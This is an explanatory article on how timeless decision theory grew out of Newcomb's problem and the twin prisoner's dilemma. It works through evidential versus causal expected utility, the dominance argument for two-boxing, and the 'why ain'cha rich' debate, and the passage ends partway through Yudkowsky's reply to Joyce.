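# How timeless decision theory arose from Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

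## Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and the two standard theories of choice

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a rule for making choices, set out in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It belongs to decision theory, a field spanning philosophy, mathematics and economics that studies how someone with given wants and beliefs ought to choose. A person who follows TDT chooses as though fixing the result of the abstract computation that goes on in their head, both there and wherever else it runs. Two older puzzles show why someone might want such a rule. In Newcomb's problem, someone has predicted your choice, and acted on the prediction, before you choose. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, you play a game once against a copy of yourself. People who reason in the usual causal way end up with less in both than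 people who make a choice that philosophers have often called irrational.

### Newcomb's problem

Two boxes stand in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before you arrived, the Predictor, a being with an excellent record of forecasting people's choices, forecast yours. If it predicted that you would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. If it predicted that you would take both, it left the opaque box empty. You know all of this. The Predictor has since left, and nobody will touch the boxes again until you choose.

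| | The Predictor foresaw one-boxing (opaque box full) | The Predictor foresaw two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought of the problem in 1960 but never published it. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, report that he would have taken only one box, since he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. Benford had written several papers with Newcomb and often discussed the problem with him. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it in 1963 from Martin Kruskal, a friend of Newcomb's at Princeton, and published the first analysis in 1969, in a volume of essays honoring the philosopher Carl Hempel. Martin Gardner introduced it to a wider public in July 1973, in his *Scientific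 American* column on mathematical games.

The column drew a great many letters, and Nozick agreed to look through them. He reported on the first 148 from readers who had tried to resolve the paradox in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Eighty-nine would take only the opaque box, 37 would take both, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed some way of cheating, and four held that no such Predictor could exist. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, by contrast, more favored two boxes (39.0%) than one (31.2%). Nozick had remarked in 1969, in a passage that Wolpert and Benford quote, that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people divide about evenly over what it is, "with large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly."

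Nozick left the Predictor's method open, but suggested imagining a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brain states to check a theory of human psychology. He also closed a loophole by stipulating that the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that you will let a random event, such as a coin toss, decide.

Later versions differ mostly in how accurate the Predictor is. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), a formal comparison of rival theories of choice, the Predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases. In Yudkowsky's blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the Predictor is a visiting superintelligence named Omega who has been right on all 100 observed occasions. In Yudkowsky's paper, the Predictor is right about 90% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take both, and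 the calculations below use that figure. With a Predictor who errs one time in ten, all four outcomes in the table are possible. It is also easier to set aside the idea that your choice must cause the earlier forecast. According to Wolpert and Benford, Nozick also wanted to avoid that idea, so he required the forecasts to be highly accurate but not perfect.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

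The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. It is named after a story in which police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or inform on the other. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The table lists your own points first.

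| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players meet once, so neither has reason to build a reputation or fear revenge, and each cares only about their own points. (If a player also cared about the other's points, the numbers in the table would change, and it would be a different game.) Whatever the other player does, you get more by defecting, 5 points instead of 3 if they cooperate and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. The same is true for the other player, so if both act on this reasoning, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each. Any payoffs in the same order produce this difficulty. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, defines the game by that order only: defecting alone beats mutual cooperation, which beats mutual defection, which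 beats cooperating alone.

People disagree about what to do in the ordinary version, which Altair attributes largely to how little they know about the opponent. In the twin version, you know that the other player is a copy of you, with the same memories, wants and habits of thought, looking at the same table in an identical room. You still cannot communicate with the copy or affect anything in its room, but any argument that persuades you will also persuade the copy. If you decide to defect because defectors do better, the copy makes the same decision for the same reason. With an exact copy, and nothing random in how either of you thinks, the game always ends with 3 points each or 1 point each, never with 5 for one player and 0 for the other. A weaker form of the puzzle arises between two people who reason in sufficiently similar ways.

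Philosophers group the two cases together as Newcomb-like problems. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes these as scenarios in which your decision can correlate with events outside you that your action does not physically cause. The Predictor's forecast and your copy's choice are both such events. The philosopher David Lewis went further and argued that a prisoner's dilemma of this kind is a Newcomb problem. The two standard theories of choice disagree about how to treat such a correlation, and they differ in one term of one formula.

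### Expected utility, and the difference between seeing and doing

A utility is a number that measures how much someone wants an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes they want more. These wants can be of any kind, including wants on behalf of other people. Utility need not be proportional to money, since a second million dollars usually means less to its owner than the first. For now, it is simplest to treat every dollar as adding the same utility.

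Most choices have uncertain results, so ranking the options requires probabilities as well as utilities. The standard method is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products, which gives the option's expected utility. Suppose a ticket pays $100 with a probability of 25% and otherwise pays nothing. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, the ticket's expected utility is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 0 = 25, so you should prefer the ticket to a sure $20 and prefer a sure $30 to the ticket. Under both standard theories, you should choose the option with the highest expected utility, but the theories use different probabilities to calculate it.

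One candidate is the conditional probability of x given a, written p(x | a). This is the share of cases where a holds in which x also holds, so p(x | a) = p(x and a) / p(a). It measures how likely you should think x is after learning a, which can differ greatly from how likely x would be if you made a happen.

Yudkowsky illustrates the gap with a wet sidewalk. To use some invented numbers, suppose it rains on 30 of 100 mornings, and the rain always wets the sidewalk. On 10 of the 70 mornings without rain, a sprinkler wets it. If you look out and see a wet sidewalk, the probability that it rained is 30/40, or 75%, because the sidewalk is wet on 40 mornings and rain fell on 30 of them. Now suppose you get up before light, knowing nothing about the weather, and pour a bucket of water over the sidewalk. The sidewalk is certainly wet, but the probability that it rained is still 30%.

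The usual notation for the probability of x if you make a true by hand, which is called an intervention, is p(x | do(a)). In the bucket case, p(rain | wet) is 75% and p(rain | do(wet)) is 30%. For the effects of the wetness, it makes no difference whether you see that the sidewalk is wet or wet it yourself, since it is slippery either way. An intervention therefore preserves the effects of an act but removes the evidence the act would otherwise give about its causes and their other effects.

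### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT), which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is the rule that you should choose the act a with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ u(x) · p(x | a)

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes x, and u(x) is the utility of each. In words, imagine receiving the news that you have done a, ask how good the world would then probably be, and do whatever would be the best news. Altair observes that this is how a careful reasoner would work out the probabilities if the decision were somebody else's. An onlooker who watches you pick up both boxes learns something about what the Predictor foresaw, and someone who follows EDT lets their own act inform them in the same way.

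Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ u(x) · p(x | do(a))

The only change is the "do". A follower of CDT considers what an act would cause and ignores anything it would merely be evidence of.

In ordinary life it rarely matters which formula you use. If you put a kettle on the stove, the probability that the water boils is the same whether you treat the act as news or as a cause, since the act is correlated with boiling only because it causes it. The formulas can disagree only when an act also carries information about something it does not affect. Altair traces the dispute to the fact that anyone making a decision has to assign probabilities to the results of every available act, though only one of those acts will happen. No one can observe what would have followed from the others, so a theory of choice has to include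 some account of how to estimate it.

### The calculation for Newcomb's problem

EDT uses probabilities conditional on your choice. With a Predictor that is 90% accurate, there is a 90% probability that it foresaw your choice, so the opaque box probably contains the million if you take only that box and is probably empty if you take both.

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Both boxes: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

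A follower of EDT takes one box, and it is not close.

For CDT, let q be your credence (your degree of belief, between 0 and 1) that the opaque box is full. Your act has no effect on what the Predictor did earlier, so q is the same on both lines.

One box: q × $1,000,000

Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever q is. At a credence of 50% the comparison is $500,000 against $501,000; at 90% it is $900,000 against $901,000. A follower of CDT therefore takes both boxes without needing to settle how likely the million is. (The dominance principle, that you should take an option which is better in every state of the world if your choice does not influence the state, leads to the same act without any arithmetic.)

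Wolpert and Benford work through similar sums and conclude that there is no real paradox, because the story is loose enough to fit two different games. In one, the probability of the forecast depends on your choice, and you should take one box. In the other, the forecast and the choice are statistically independent, and you should take both. Their arithmetic is right, but it does not describe a careful two-boxer very well. If forecast and choice were independent, the Predictor could not tell one-boxers from two-boxers, and in the story it can. A follower of CDT can agree with a one-boxer on every fact in the story, including the 90% record, and still take both boxes, because the "do" in the formula concerns only what the act causes, and taking the transparent box has no effect on what is inside the opaque one.

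How good does the Predictor have to be before a follower of EDT takes one box? Call the accuracy r, the same for people who take one box and people who take both. One-boxing has the higher conditional expected utility when

r × 1,000,000 > r × 1,000 + (1 − r) × 1,001,000

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r. Adding 1,000,000r to both sides gives 2,000,000r > 1,001,000, so r must be greater than 0.5005, or 50.05%. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner in favor of taking one box had worked out this cutoff, and Nozick observed that some of them saw no problem left to discuss.

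This surprisingly low figure assumes that the Predictor is equally accurate with one-boxers and two-boxers. In a town where 90% of people take both boxes, a Predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everyone is right 90% of the time. But the opaque box is then always empty, so the choice carries no information about its contents, and a follower of EDT would take both boxes and be $1,000 better off. EDT's recommendation depends on how much more often one-boxers find the million than two-boxers do. If one-boxers find it with probability f and two-boxers with probability g, one-boxing has the higher conditional expected utility when f − g is more than 0.001, the ratio of the visible $1,000 to the million. If the Predictor correctly predicts 90% of each group, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1, so the gap is 0.8, or 800 times the threshold.

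The cutoff also depends on the assumption that every dollar is worth the same, and Nozick pointed out that it would shift otherwise. The shift is small. If utility grows only with the square root of the money, a million dollars is worth about 32 times as much as a thousand, and the same inequality gives a cutoff of about 50.8%.

The puzzle does not depend on a being with supernatural powers. George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, objected in one of the letters that the Predictor would need to gather information faster than light to know every signal that was about to reach your eyes. That may be a good objection to a perfect Predictor, but it doesn't apply to an old friend who guesses right 60% of the time. At that accuracy, the conditional expected utilities are already $600,000 for taking one box and $401,000 for taking both.

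### The same two formulas in the twin prisoner's dilemma

We can treat the points as utilities. If the other player is an exact copy of you, the probability that the copy cooperates is 1 given that you cooperate and 0 given that you defect. Under EDT, cooperation is worth 3 and defection 1, so you cooperate.

Under CDT, the copy's choice is a fact that you do not influence. Let q be your credence that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3q, and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), which is 1 + 4q. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + q, which is at least 1 point and grows as you become more confident that the copy will cooperate. Altair concludes that a follower of CDT always defects if the payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. Two such players each get the payoff for mutual defection when both could have had the payoff for mutual cooperation.

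### Who leaves with more

If 100 followers of EDT visit the 90% Predictor, they all take one box. On average, 90 of them find the million and 10 find nothing, for a total of $90,000,000, or $900,000 per person. If 100 followers of CDT visit, they all take both boxes. On average, 90 of them leave with $1,000 and 10 leave with $1,001,000, for a total of $10,100,000, or $101,000 per person. In the copy game, a follower of EDT gets 3 points and a follower of CDT gets 1.

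This should not surprise anyone in the CDT group. Someone who knows that they follow CDT knows that they will take both boxes, and they know the Predictor's record, so before opening anything they can put their credence that the opaque box is full at about 10%. With q at 0.1, the causal formula gives two-boxing an expected $101,000, the same figure EDT gives. The theories disagree about what this person should expect from taking one box. EDT's figure is $900,000, while CDT's is only $100,000, because leaving the transparent box behind would not put a million in the other.

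In one of the letters to Gardner, the economist William Bamberger argued for two-boxing. He said the one-boxer's calculation compares the average winnings of two groups of people, when it should compare the two payoffs open to one individual. Nozick replied that this leaves open the hard question of how one individual should work out the probability of each payoff. EDT and CDT answer that question differently, so neither provides a neutral standard for judging the other.

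In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) count it in favor of their theory, a successor to TDT, that its followers get more money in Newcomb's problem than followers of CDT do. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the one-boxer asks the two-boxer, "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" Defenders of CDT accept that one-boxers get more, but they dispute whether this is evidence about which choice is better, because every two-boxer got $1,000 more than they would have by taking only one of the same boxes. This leaves open whether a rule for choosing can be correct if the people who follow it can see in advance that they will get less than the people who break it.

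## The dominance argument for taking both boxes

Spencer and Wells point out in *Why Take Both Boxes?* that two-boxers cannot settle the dispute by citing CDT, and one-boxers cannot settle it by citing EDT, because each side rejects the other's formula. Two-boxers therefore usually rely on a four-premise argument that does not mention expected utility.

1. The opaque box already holds either $1,000,000 or nothing.
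2. If it holds the million, you get $1,001,000 from both boxes and $1,000,000 from one. If it is empty, you get $1,000 from both boxes and nothing from one. Either way, taking both gives you $1,000 more.
3. Your choice does not cause the opaque box to be full or empty.
4. If one option is better than another in every possible state of the world, and your choice does not influence which state holds, you should take the better option.

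Therefore, you should take both boxes.

The first three premises only restate the story and do some subtraction. The fourth is the dominance principle, and it is the only premise about what anyone ought to do. (One option dominates another if it is better in every state.)

The argument contains no probabilities. Its conclusion would be the same whether the Predictor were right 60% or 99.9% of the time, and even if the transparent box held one dollar and the opaque box might hold a billion. Two-boxers like this because it avoids hard questions about probability. One-boxers find it suspicious that the Predictor's record, the strangest fact in the problem, makes no difference.

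The same argument supports defecting in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

### The friend behind the box

Yudkowsky describes a version in which the opaque box has no back. A friend stands behind it and can see whether the million is there, but she cannot signal to you. If she sees the million, she hopes you will take both boxes, since you would then leave with $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If she sees an empty box, she also hopes you will take both, since $1,000 is better than nothing. You can work this out yourself, so you know what she would advise even though you don't know what she sees.

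The friend makes the argument more vivid and also adds to it, because she wants what you want, knows everything you know, and knows the one further fact that matters. It is normally foolish to go against such a person's advice. Nozick's 1969 paper has a similar observer, and he asked whether you would really pass up $1,000 in plain view and also ignore the observer's hopes.

A one-boxer can reply that you and your friend are in different positions. Your choice tells her nothing new about the contents because she has seen them, but it is still strong evidence for you because you haven't. This is a fair reply, but it has an uncomfortable consequence for followers of EDT. If they could look inside the box, they would take both boxes whatever they saw, because their choice would no longer be evidence about the contents. They know this before looking, and they also know that the Predictor leaves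 the box empty for people it foresees will look and then take both, so they have a reason not to look. Two-boxers find it odd that someone would avoid free information about how much money is in front of them.

### Why dominance needs an independence condition

The argument needs the second half of premise 4, that your choice doesn't influence the state. Spencer and Wells show this with a case they adapt from the philosopher James Joyce. A moviegoer parks her car, and an extortionist tells her he will smash her windshield unless she pays him $10. She has good reason to believe him, and a new windshield costs $1,000. The table lists what she loses.

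| | The windshield is unbroken when she returns | The windshield is broken when she returns |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | $10 | $1,010 |
| She refuses | $0 | $1,000 |

Whether or not her windshield is smashed, she loses $10 less by refusing, so refusing dominates paying. Refusing would still be absurd, because she would save $10 and lose a windshield.

Spencer and Wells explain the mistake using what they call the actual value of an option, which is the value of whatever would happen if you took it. Suppose the moviegoer refuses to pay and comes back to a broken windshield. In the table's "broken" column, paying costs $1,010. But if she had paid, the windshield would have been unbroken and she would have lost only $10. Her choice changes which column she is in, so comparing two entries in the same column does not tell her which option would leave her better off.

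In Newcomb's problem, your choice does not affect which column you are in. If the opaque box is full, it would be full whichever option you took, so you could get only the two amounts in the "full" column. The same is true of the "empty" column if the box is empty. You don't know which column you are in, but you know that you would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Spencer and Wells call a state causally act-independent if the person choosing knows that they have no causal influence over whether it holds. When one option is better in every state of this kind, it is certain to have the higher actual value.

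### Causal and probabilistic independence

A state S can be independent of your choice in two ways. It is causally independent if nothing you can do would cause or prevent it. It is probabilistically independent if it is equally probable given each of your options, so that p(S | a) = p(S | b) for any two acts a and b. The state of the moviegoer's windshield is not independent in either sense, since paying protects the windshield and also makes it likely that the windshield is unbroken. Her case therefore shows that dominance needs some independence condition, but it doesn't show which of the two.

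| | Is the state causally independent of your choice? | Is it probabilistically independent? | Should you take the dominant option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bet on a coin that someone has already tossed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The extortionist | No | No | No |
| Newcomb's problem | Yes | No | Disputed |

In Newcomb's problem the two kinds of independence come apart, and the disagreement over premise 4 is about which of them the principle requires.

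A follower of EDT has no quarrel with dominance when the states are probabilistically independent. Under EDT, the advantage of taking both boxes over taking one is

Σ p(S | both) · u(both, S) − Σ p(S | one) · u(one, S)

where the sums run over the states. If each state has the same probability p(S) given either act, this becomes

Σ p(S) · [u(both, S) − u(one, S)]

If taking both boxes is better in every state, every term in the square brackets is positive, so the total is positive too. If the probabilities of the states depend on the choice, the two sums use different weights and you can't combine them this way. In Newcomb's problem, both bracketed terms are $1,000, but the conditional expected utility of taking both boxes minus that of taking one is $101,000 − $900,000, or −$799,000.

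Under CDT, if the acts don't affect the state, both acts get the same weights, so a dominant option always has the higher expected utility. Spencer and Wells note that the causal form of the dominance principle follows from the rule of maximizing causal expected utility. The probabilistic form likewise follows from the evidential rule. The argument is therefore less neutral than it looked. It doesn't require calculating an expected utility, but asking what "influence" means in premise 4 reopens the old dispute.

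In his 1963 doctoral dissertation, Nozick suggested that people should use dominance only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, though Newcomb's problem gave him some reservations. By 1969 he thought that what mattered was whether the acts influenced the states, although he admitted that he was using "influence" and "affect" without explaining them.

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) support the causal reading with the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. If the opaque box is empty, taking only that box would get you nothing. People who take one box usually find a million, but that does not help you if yours is empty. A one-boxer can answer that you don't know whether yours is empty, and that it would be strange to decide as if your own choice told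 you nothing about it.

The argument also depends on how we read "if you took only that box". Gibbard and Harper keep the past as it was and change only the act and its effects. In conversation, people sometimes let the past vary as well: "If I took one box, the Predictor would have seen that coming, so the million would be there." Philosophers call this a backtracking conditional, and Spencer and Wells exclude such conditionals from their definition of causal expected utility. Someone who thinks backtracking conditionals are the right guide to action will not agree that the contents are fixed in the way the argument needs.

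### Choosing the states

Dominance also depends on how you divide up the possibilities. So far the states have been "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty". If we instead use "the Predictor is right" and "the Predictor is wrong", the four possible payoffs stay the same but are arranged differently.

| | The Predictor is right | The Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
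| You take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither option dominates now, because taking one box is better in the first column and taking both is better in the second. If the Predictor is right 90% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, these new states are probabilistically independent of your choice, so you can weight the columns by 0.9 and 0.1 in both rows. The expected payoff is then $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, as under EDT.

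A causal theorist has a good reason to reject the second table, because you influence whether the Predictor is right. If the million is in the box, the Predictor predicted that you would take one box, and you make that prediction right by taking one and wrong by taking both. The "right" column compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, but those amounts are never both available to the same person, because one requires a full box and the other an empty one. For a causal theorist, comparing the choices within that column repeats the moviegoer's mistake of treating a state as fixed when it depends on what you do.

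We can redraw the moviegoer's table in the same way, with the states "the extortionist does as he said" and "the extortionist does the opposite". If he does as he said, she loses $10 by paying and $1,000 by refusing. If he does the opposite, she loses $1,010 by paying and nothing by refusing. Neither option dominates, and if she is 90% confident that he will do as he said, her expected loss is $110 if she pays and $900 if she refuses. This is the correct way to set out her decision, because we can suppose that whether he keeps his word does not depend on whether she pays.

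The redrawn table has the same pattern in both stories, and a causal theorist can consistently accept it in one and reject it in the other, because they want states that the choice does not influence. Those states are the extortionist's character in the parking lot and the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem. Someone who wants states that are probabilistically independent of the choice will prefer "right" and "wrong" in Newcomb's problem, at least when the Predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. The dispute over states is therefore the same as the dispute over which kind of independence matters, and a one-boxer cannot win it just by drawing a different table.

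### A two-boxer's objection to the principle

Some two-boxers reject premise 4. Spencer and Wells, for example, think it is false even when the states are causally independent, and they offer a counterexample they call the Semi-Frustrater.

You have to press a white button or a black button, with either your right hand or your left, and you receive whatever is in the box of the same color. A predictor who wants to frustrate you has put $100 in the box she expected you not to choose and left the other empty. You get an extra $5 for using your right hand. But the predictor scanned only half of your brain. Her predictions are right 90% of the time when people use their right hand, and only 50% of the time when they use their left.

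Whichever button you press, using your right hand causally dominates using your left, because the money is already in place and using your right hand gets you $5 more. But people who use their right hand get $105 only 10% of the time and $5 otherwise, for an average of $15. People who use their left hand get $100 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $50. Spencer and Wells think you should use your left hand, and therefore that it is sometimes rational to choose a causally dominated option.

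Spencer and Wells still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because a follower of CDT can have a stable plan there. You can be confident that you will take both boxes and that this option has the highest causal expected utility. With the Semi-Frustrater, you can't be confident of both your choice and its having the highest causal expected utility. Once you are confident that you will press the white button with your right hand, you should expect the money to be in the black box. They think a measure of value should decide what you do only if it can guide you, and that it can guide you only if you can know which option it favors and still know this on the supposition that you take that option.

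Spencer and Wells acknowledge that many experts regard the dominance principle as beyond question. A two-boxer who shares that view could simply use their right hand and accept the consequences. If Spencer and Wells are right, premise 4 is too broad, but this doesn't help a one-boxer much, because their repaired argument still concludes that you should take both boxes.

### Nozick's hesitation and the surveys

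Nozick defended two-boxing with less confidence than the argument might suggest. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes at length, he wrote, "I believe that one should take what is in both boxes," and immediately added that he feared he had not convinced the other side. He then challenged one-boxers to explain why they rejected dominance here but accepted it in other cases where an act is evidence of a state it does not cause. (Those cases resemble what philosophers now call Solomon's problem, in which an act and a misfortune have a common cause.)

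He granted that the right choice is less clear in Newcomb's problem than in the other cases. Even if nobody can find a difference that justifies treating them differently, he argued, the two-boxer still has to explain why Newcomb's problem is less clear. Yudkowsky also attributes to him the proposal that a prudent person should calculate both the causal and the evidential expected utility and combine them with some weighting. Whether that person took one box or two would depend on the weights and the size of the prizes, whereas the amounts make no difference in the dominance argument.

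*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) reports that Nozick returned to the problem in 1974 and again in his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality*. By then he had concluded that no one had offered a completely convincing solution.

Philosophers still disagree. *Survey Results*, from the online philosophy index PhilPapers, reports that in 2020, 39.0% favored taking two boxes, 31.2% favored taking one, and 30.8% gave some other answer. These are shares of the 1,071 people who answered the question. The other 714 of the 1,785 respondents skipped it or said they did not know enough about it.

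Decision theorists favored two-boxing more than philosophers in general did. At 100 departments, most of them well-ranked with doctoral programs, 43% of the 470 philosophers who answered favored two boxes and 28% favored one. Among the 48 decision theorists in the full survey, 73% favored two boxes and 21% favored one. That is a small group, and people who find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to become decision theorists. But the result suggests that two-boxing is not a beginner's mistake that training corrects.

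### Whether the problem is ill-posed

Some writers think that the disagreement has lasted so long because the question is defective. In *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford derive their two games from two ways of writing the joint probability of your choice y and the forecast g:

p(y, g) = p(g | y) · p(y) and p(y, g) = p(y | g) · p(g)

Both equations are always true, but each suggests a different game. In the first, the Predictor controls p(g | y), its accuracy for each choice, and you control p(y), the probability that you make each choice. You do best by taking one box. In the second, the Predictor controls p(g), the probability of each forecast, and you control p(y | g), which must be the same for every forecast because you can't see the forecast. You do best by taking both boxes.

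Wolpert and Benford show that you can't play both games at once. Suppose the Predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice, and you are equally likely to take one box or both. Then you take one box in 90% of the cases where the Predictor predicted one-boxing, and in 10% of the cases where it predicted two-boxing. Your choice is not independent of the prediction, so you don't have the control that the second game gives you. Any accuracy above 50% produces this conflict, unless you are certain to make one particular choice.

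The mathematics is sound, but a two-boxer does not have to play the second game, since premise 3 is compatible with a close correlation between choice and forecast. Wolpert and Benford consider the concept of causality controversial and count it as an advantage that they don't need it. But premises 3 and 4 are about causal influence, so no one can use a model that leaves out causes to show that they are false or don't apply.

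Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, goes further and calls the problem a pseudo-problem. On his "no-box" view, there is no right choice. He was following Richard Jeffrey, who by 2004 no longer regarded Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem and compared it to M. C. Escher's drawing of a staircase that climbs forever and ends where it began. Slezak thinks the trouble is self-reference. He regards the Predictor as a kind of mirror, so that you are playing a prisoner's dilemma against yourself. Trying to outwit it means trying to choose the opposite of what it predicts. Since it predicts whatever you choose, you are trying to choose the opposite of what you choose. Slezak compares this to the liar paradox, the sentence that is false if it is true and true if it is false.

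This describes someone trying to defy a perfect Predictor well, but two-boxers aren't doing that. They intend to take both boxes whatever the forecast was, and they expect the Predictor to have foreseen it. Making a choice that someone has correctly predicted involves no contradiction. Slezak's own Predictor is right only 95% of the time, so even defiance could succeed.

Slezak also describes how someone could stage the problem in a laboratory. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity that begins around 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of having decided. A computer could use this signal to either put the million in the opaque box or leave it empty before the subject consciously chose. He thinks the experiment would show that it is futile to include a prediction of your own behavior in your deliberations. But if someone could run it, a real person facing two real boxes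 would still have to decide how many to take, and calling the problem an illusion would not help them decide.

### The premise a one-boxer has to deny

The argument proves that the two boxes together always contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Anyone who takes only the opaque box leaves behind $1,000 that they could have taken without changing what was in it. If dominance requires only causal independence, they made a mistake. The fact that one-boxers usually end up richer does not by itself show which premise is false.

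If "influence" in premise 4 means causal influence, a one-boxer has to deny the premise. They can replace it with the probabilistic version, which still applies to a coin already tossed but not to Newcomb's problem. They then have to answer Nozick's challenge about the other cases in which an act is only evidence of a state.

The other possibility is to accept premise 4 but understand "influence" more broadly, so that a choice can influence the contents of the box without causing them. Premise 3 would then be true but not enough to reach the conclusion. Yudkowsky's theory depends on such a claim, so he has to explain how your choice could influence what someone put in the box before you chose.

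## Whether Newcomb's problem punishes rational people

One-boxers also have an argument that doesn't depend on what "influence" means. People who take one box leave with far more money on average than people who take both, and everyone can work this out before choosing. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the one-boxers' taunt.

The argument won't persuade two-boxers if it assumes that the rational option is the one with the highest average return among the people who take it. That average is the option's conditional expected utility, so the assumption depends on EDT, which two-boxers reject. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells prefers to treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation, like a doctor's inference from symptoms to a disease. One-boxers regularly end up richer. If the best explanation is that they choose well and two-boxers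 choose badly, then two-boxing is a mistake, but two-boxers explain the gap differently.

### The million that two-boxers could not have had

Gibbard and Harper held that if someone predicts behavior very well and pays people in advance for irrational acts, irrational people will get rich. Causal theorists compare this to a superintelligence that pays people to believe that the sky is green, which would make the believers wealthy without making their belief true.

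Lewis, a two-boxer himself, gave the same answer in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He said two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in the box when they chose. They are not rich because "the riches were reserved for the irrational." Lewis called the money a "pre-reward" to avoid suggesting that an irrational act causes the earlier payment.

Lewis did not expect this to persuade one-boxers. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a good enough Predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. He concluded that they could not, because a follower of EDT can consistently deny it. To show this, he imagined that the Predictor instead fills the opaque box only for people about to make the choice that is irrational under EDT. As before, let f and g be the probabilities of a full box given one-boxing and two-boxing.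 Under EDT, one-boxing is better when f − g is more than 0.001 and worse when it is less.

- Suppose f − g is more than 0.001. Two-boxing is then the irrational choice, so the Predictor fills the box for two-boxers. But that puts f near 0 and g near 1, so f − g is near −1.
- Suppose f − g is less than 0.001. One-boxing is then the irrational choice, so the Predictor fills the box for one-boxers. But that puts f near 1 and g near 0, so f − g is near 1.
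- Suppose f − g is exactly 0.001. Neither choice is irrational, so the Predictor never leaves a million. But then f and g are both about 0, and so is the gap between them.

Every case contradicts itself, so no Predictor could carry out this policy. Once you know which choice comes with a million, that choice is rational under EDT. A follower of EDT might lose out through bad luck or a surprise, but unlike a follower of CDT, they can't be sure, while choosing, that the Predictor has already richly rewarded the choice they reject. Lewis called the result a standoff, in which two-boxers can consistently hold that the one-boxers' millions prove nothing, and one-boxers that they prove a great deal.

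### Rachel and Irene

James Joyce gave the two-boxer's answer in more detail in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). His version of Newcomb's problem, which Greene borrows in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), uses a bank account instead of boxes. On a Monday, a rich psychologist who knows you very well offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he had put $1,000,000 in your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to take it.

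Irene refuses the bill and finds a million in her account, while Rachel takes the bill and finds nothing in hers. When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel replies that she is not the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse. She knew this about herself, so she had good reason to think her account was empty. She took the $1,000 because it was the most she could get.

Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Joyce thinks Rachel should admit that she does, because she would have been better off as the kind of person who refuses the $1,000. But Rachel can admit this without thinking that refusing is the right choice. In Joyce's words, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice." Irene could have had $1,001,000 but settled for $1,000,000, while Rachel could have had $1,000 or nothing and took the $1,000. On this view, Irene had much better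 options, but only Rachel chose the best one available to her.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky quotes this exchange in his 2008 blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* and rejects Joyce's conclusion. His main principle is that "Rational agents should WIN", where winning means getting more of whatever you care about, including other people's happiness. He argues that you should change a way of thinking that predictably loses, however reasonable it seems. He thinks two-boxers have become attached to a "ritual of cognition" and forgotten why they wanted one.

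Yudkowsky also thinks Rachel's envy shows a flaw in her reasoning, and his advice is, "Just do the act you envy." You can sensibly envy someone's genes if a powerful being rewards people for having them. But the psychologist cares only whether Irene will refuse the bill, not about her genes or how she reasons, and Rachel could have refused it too.

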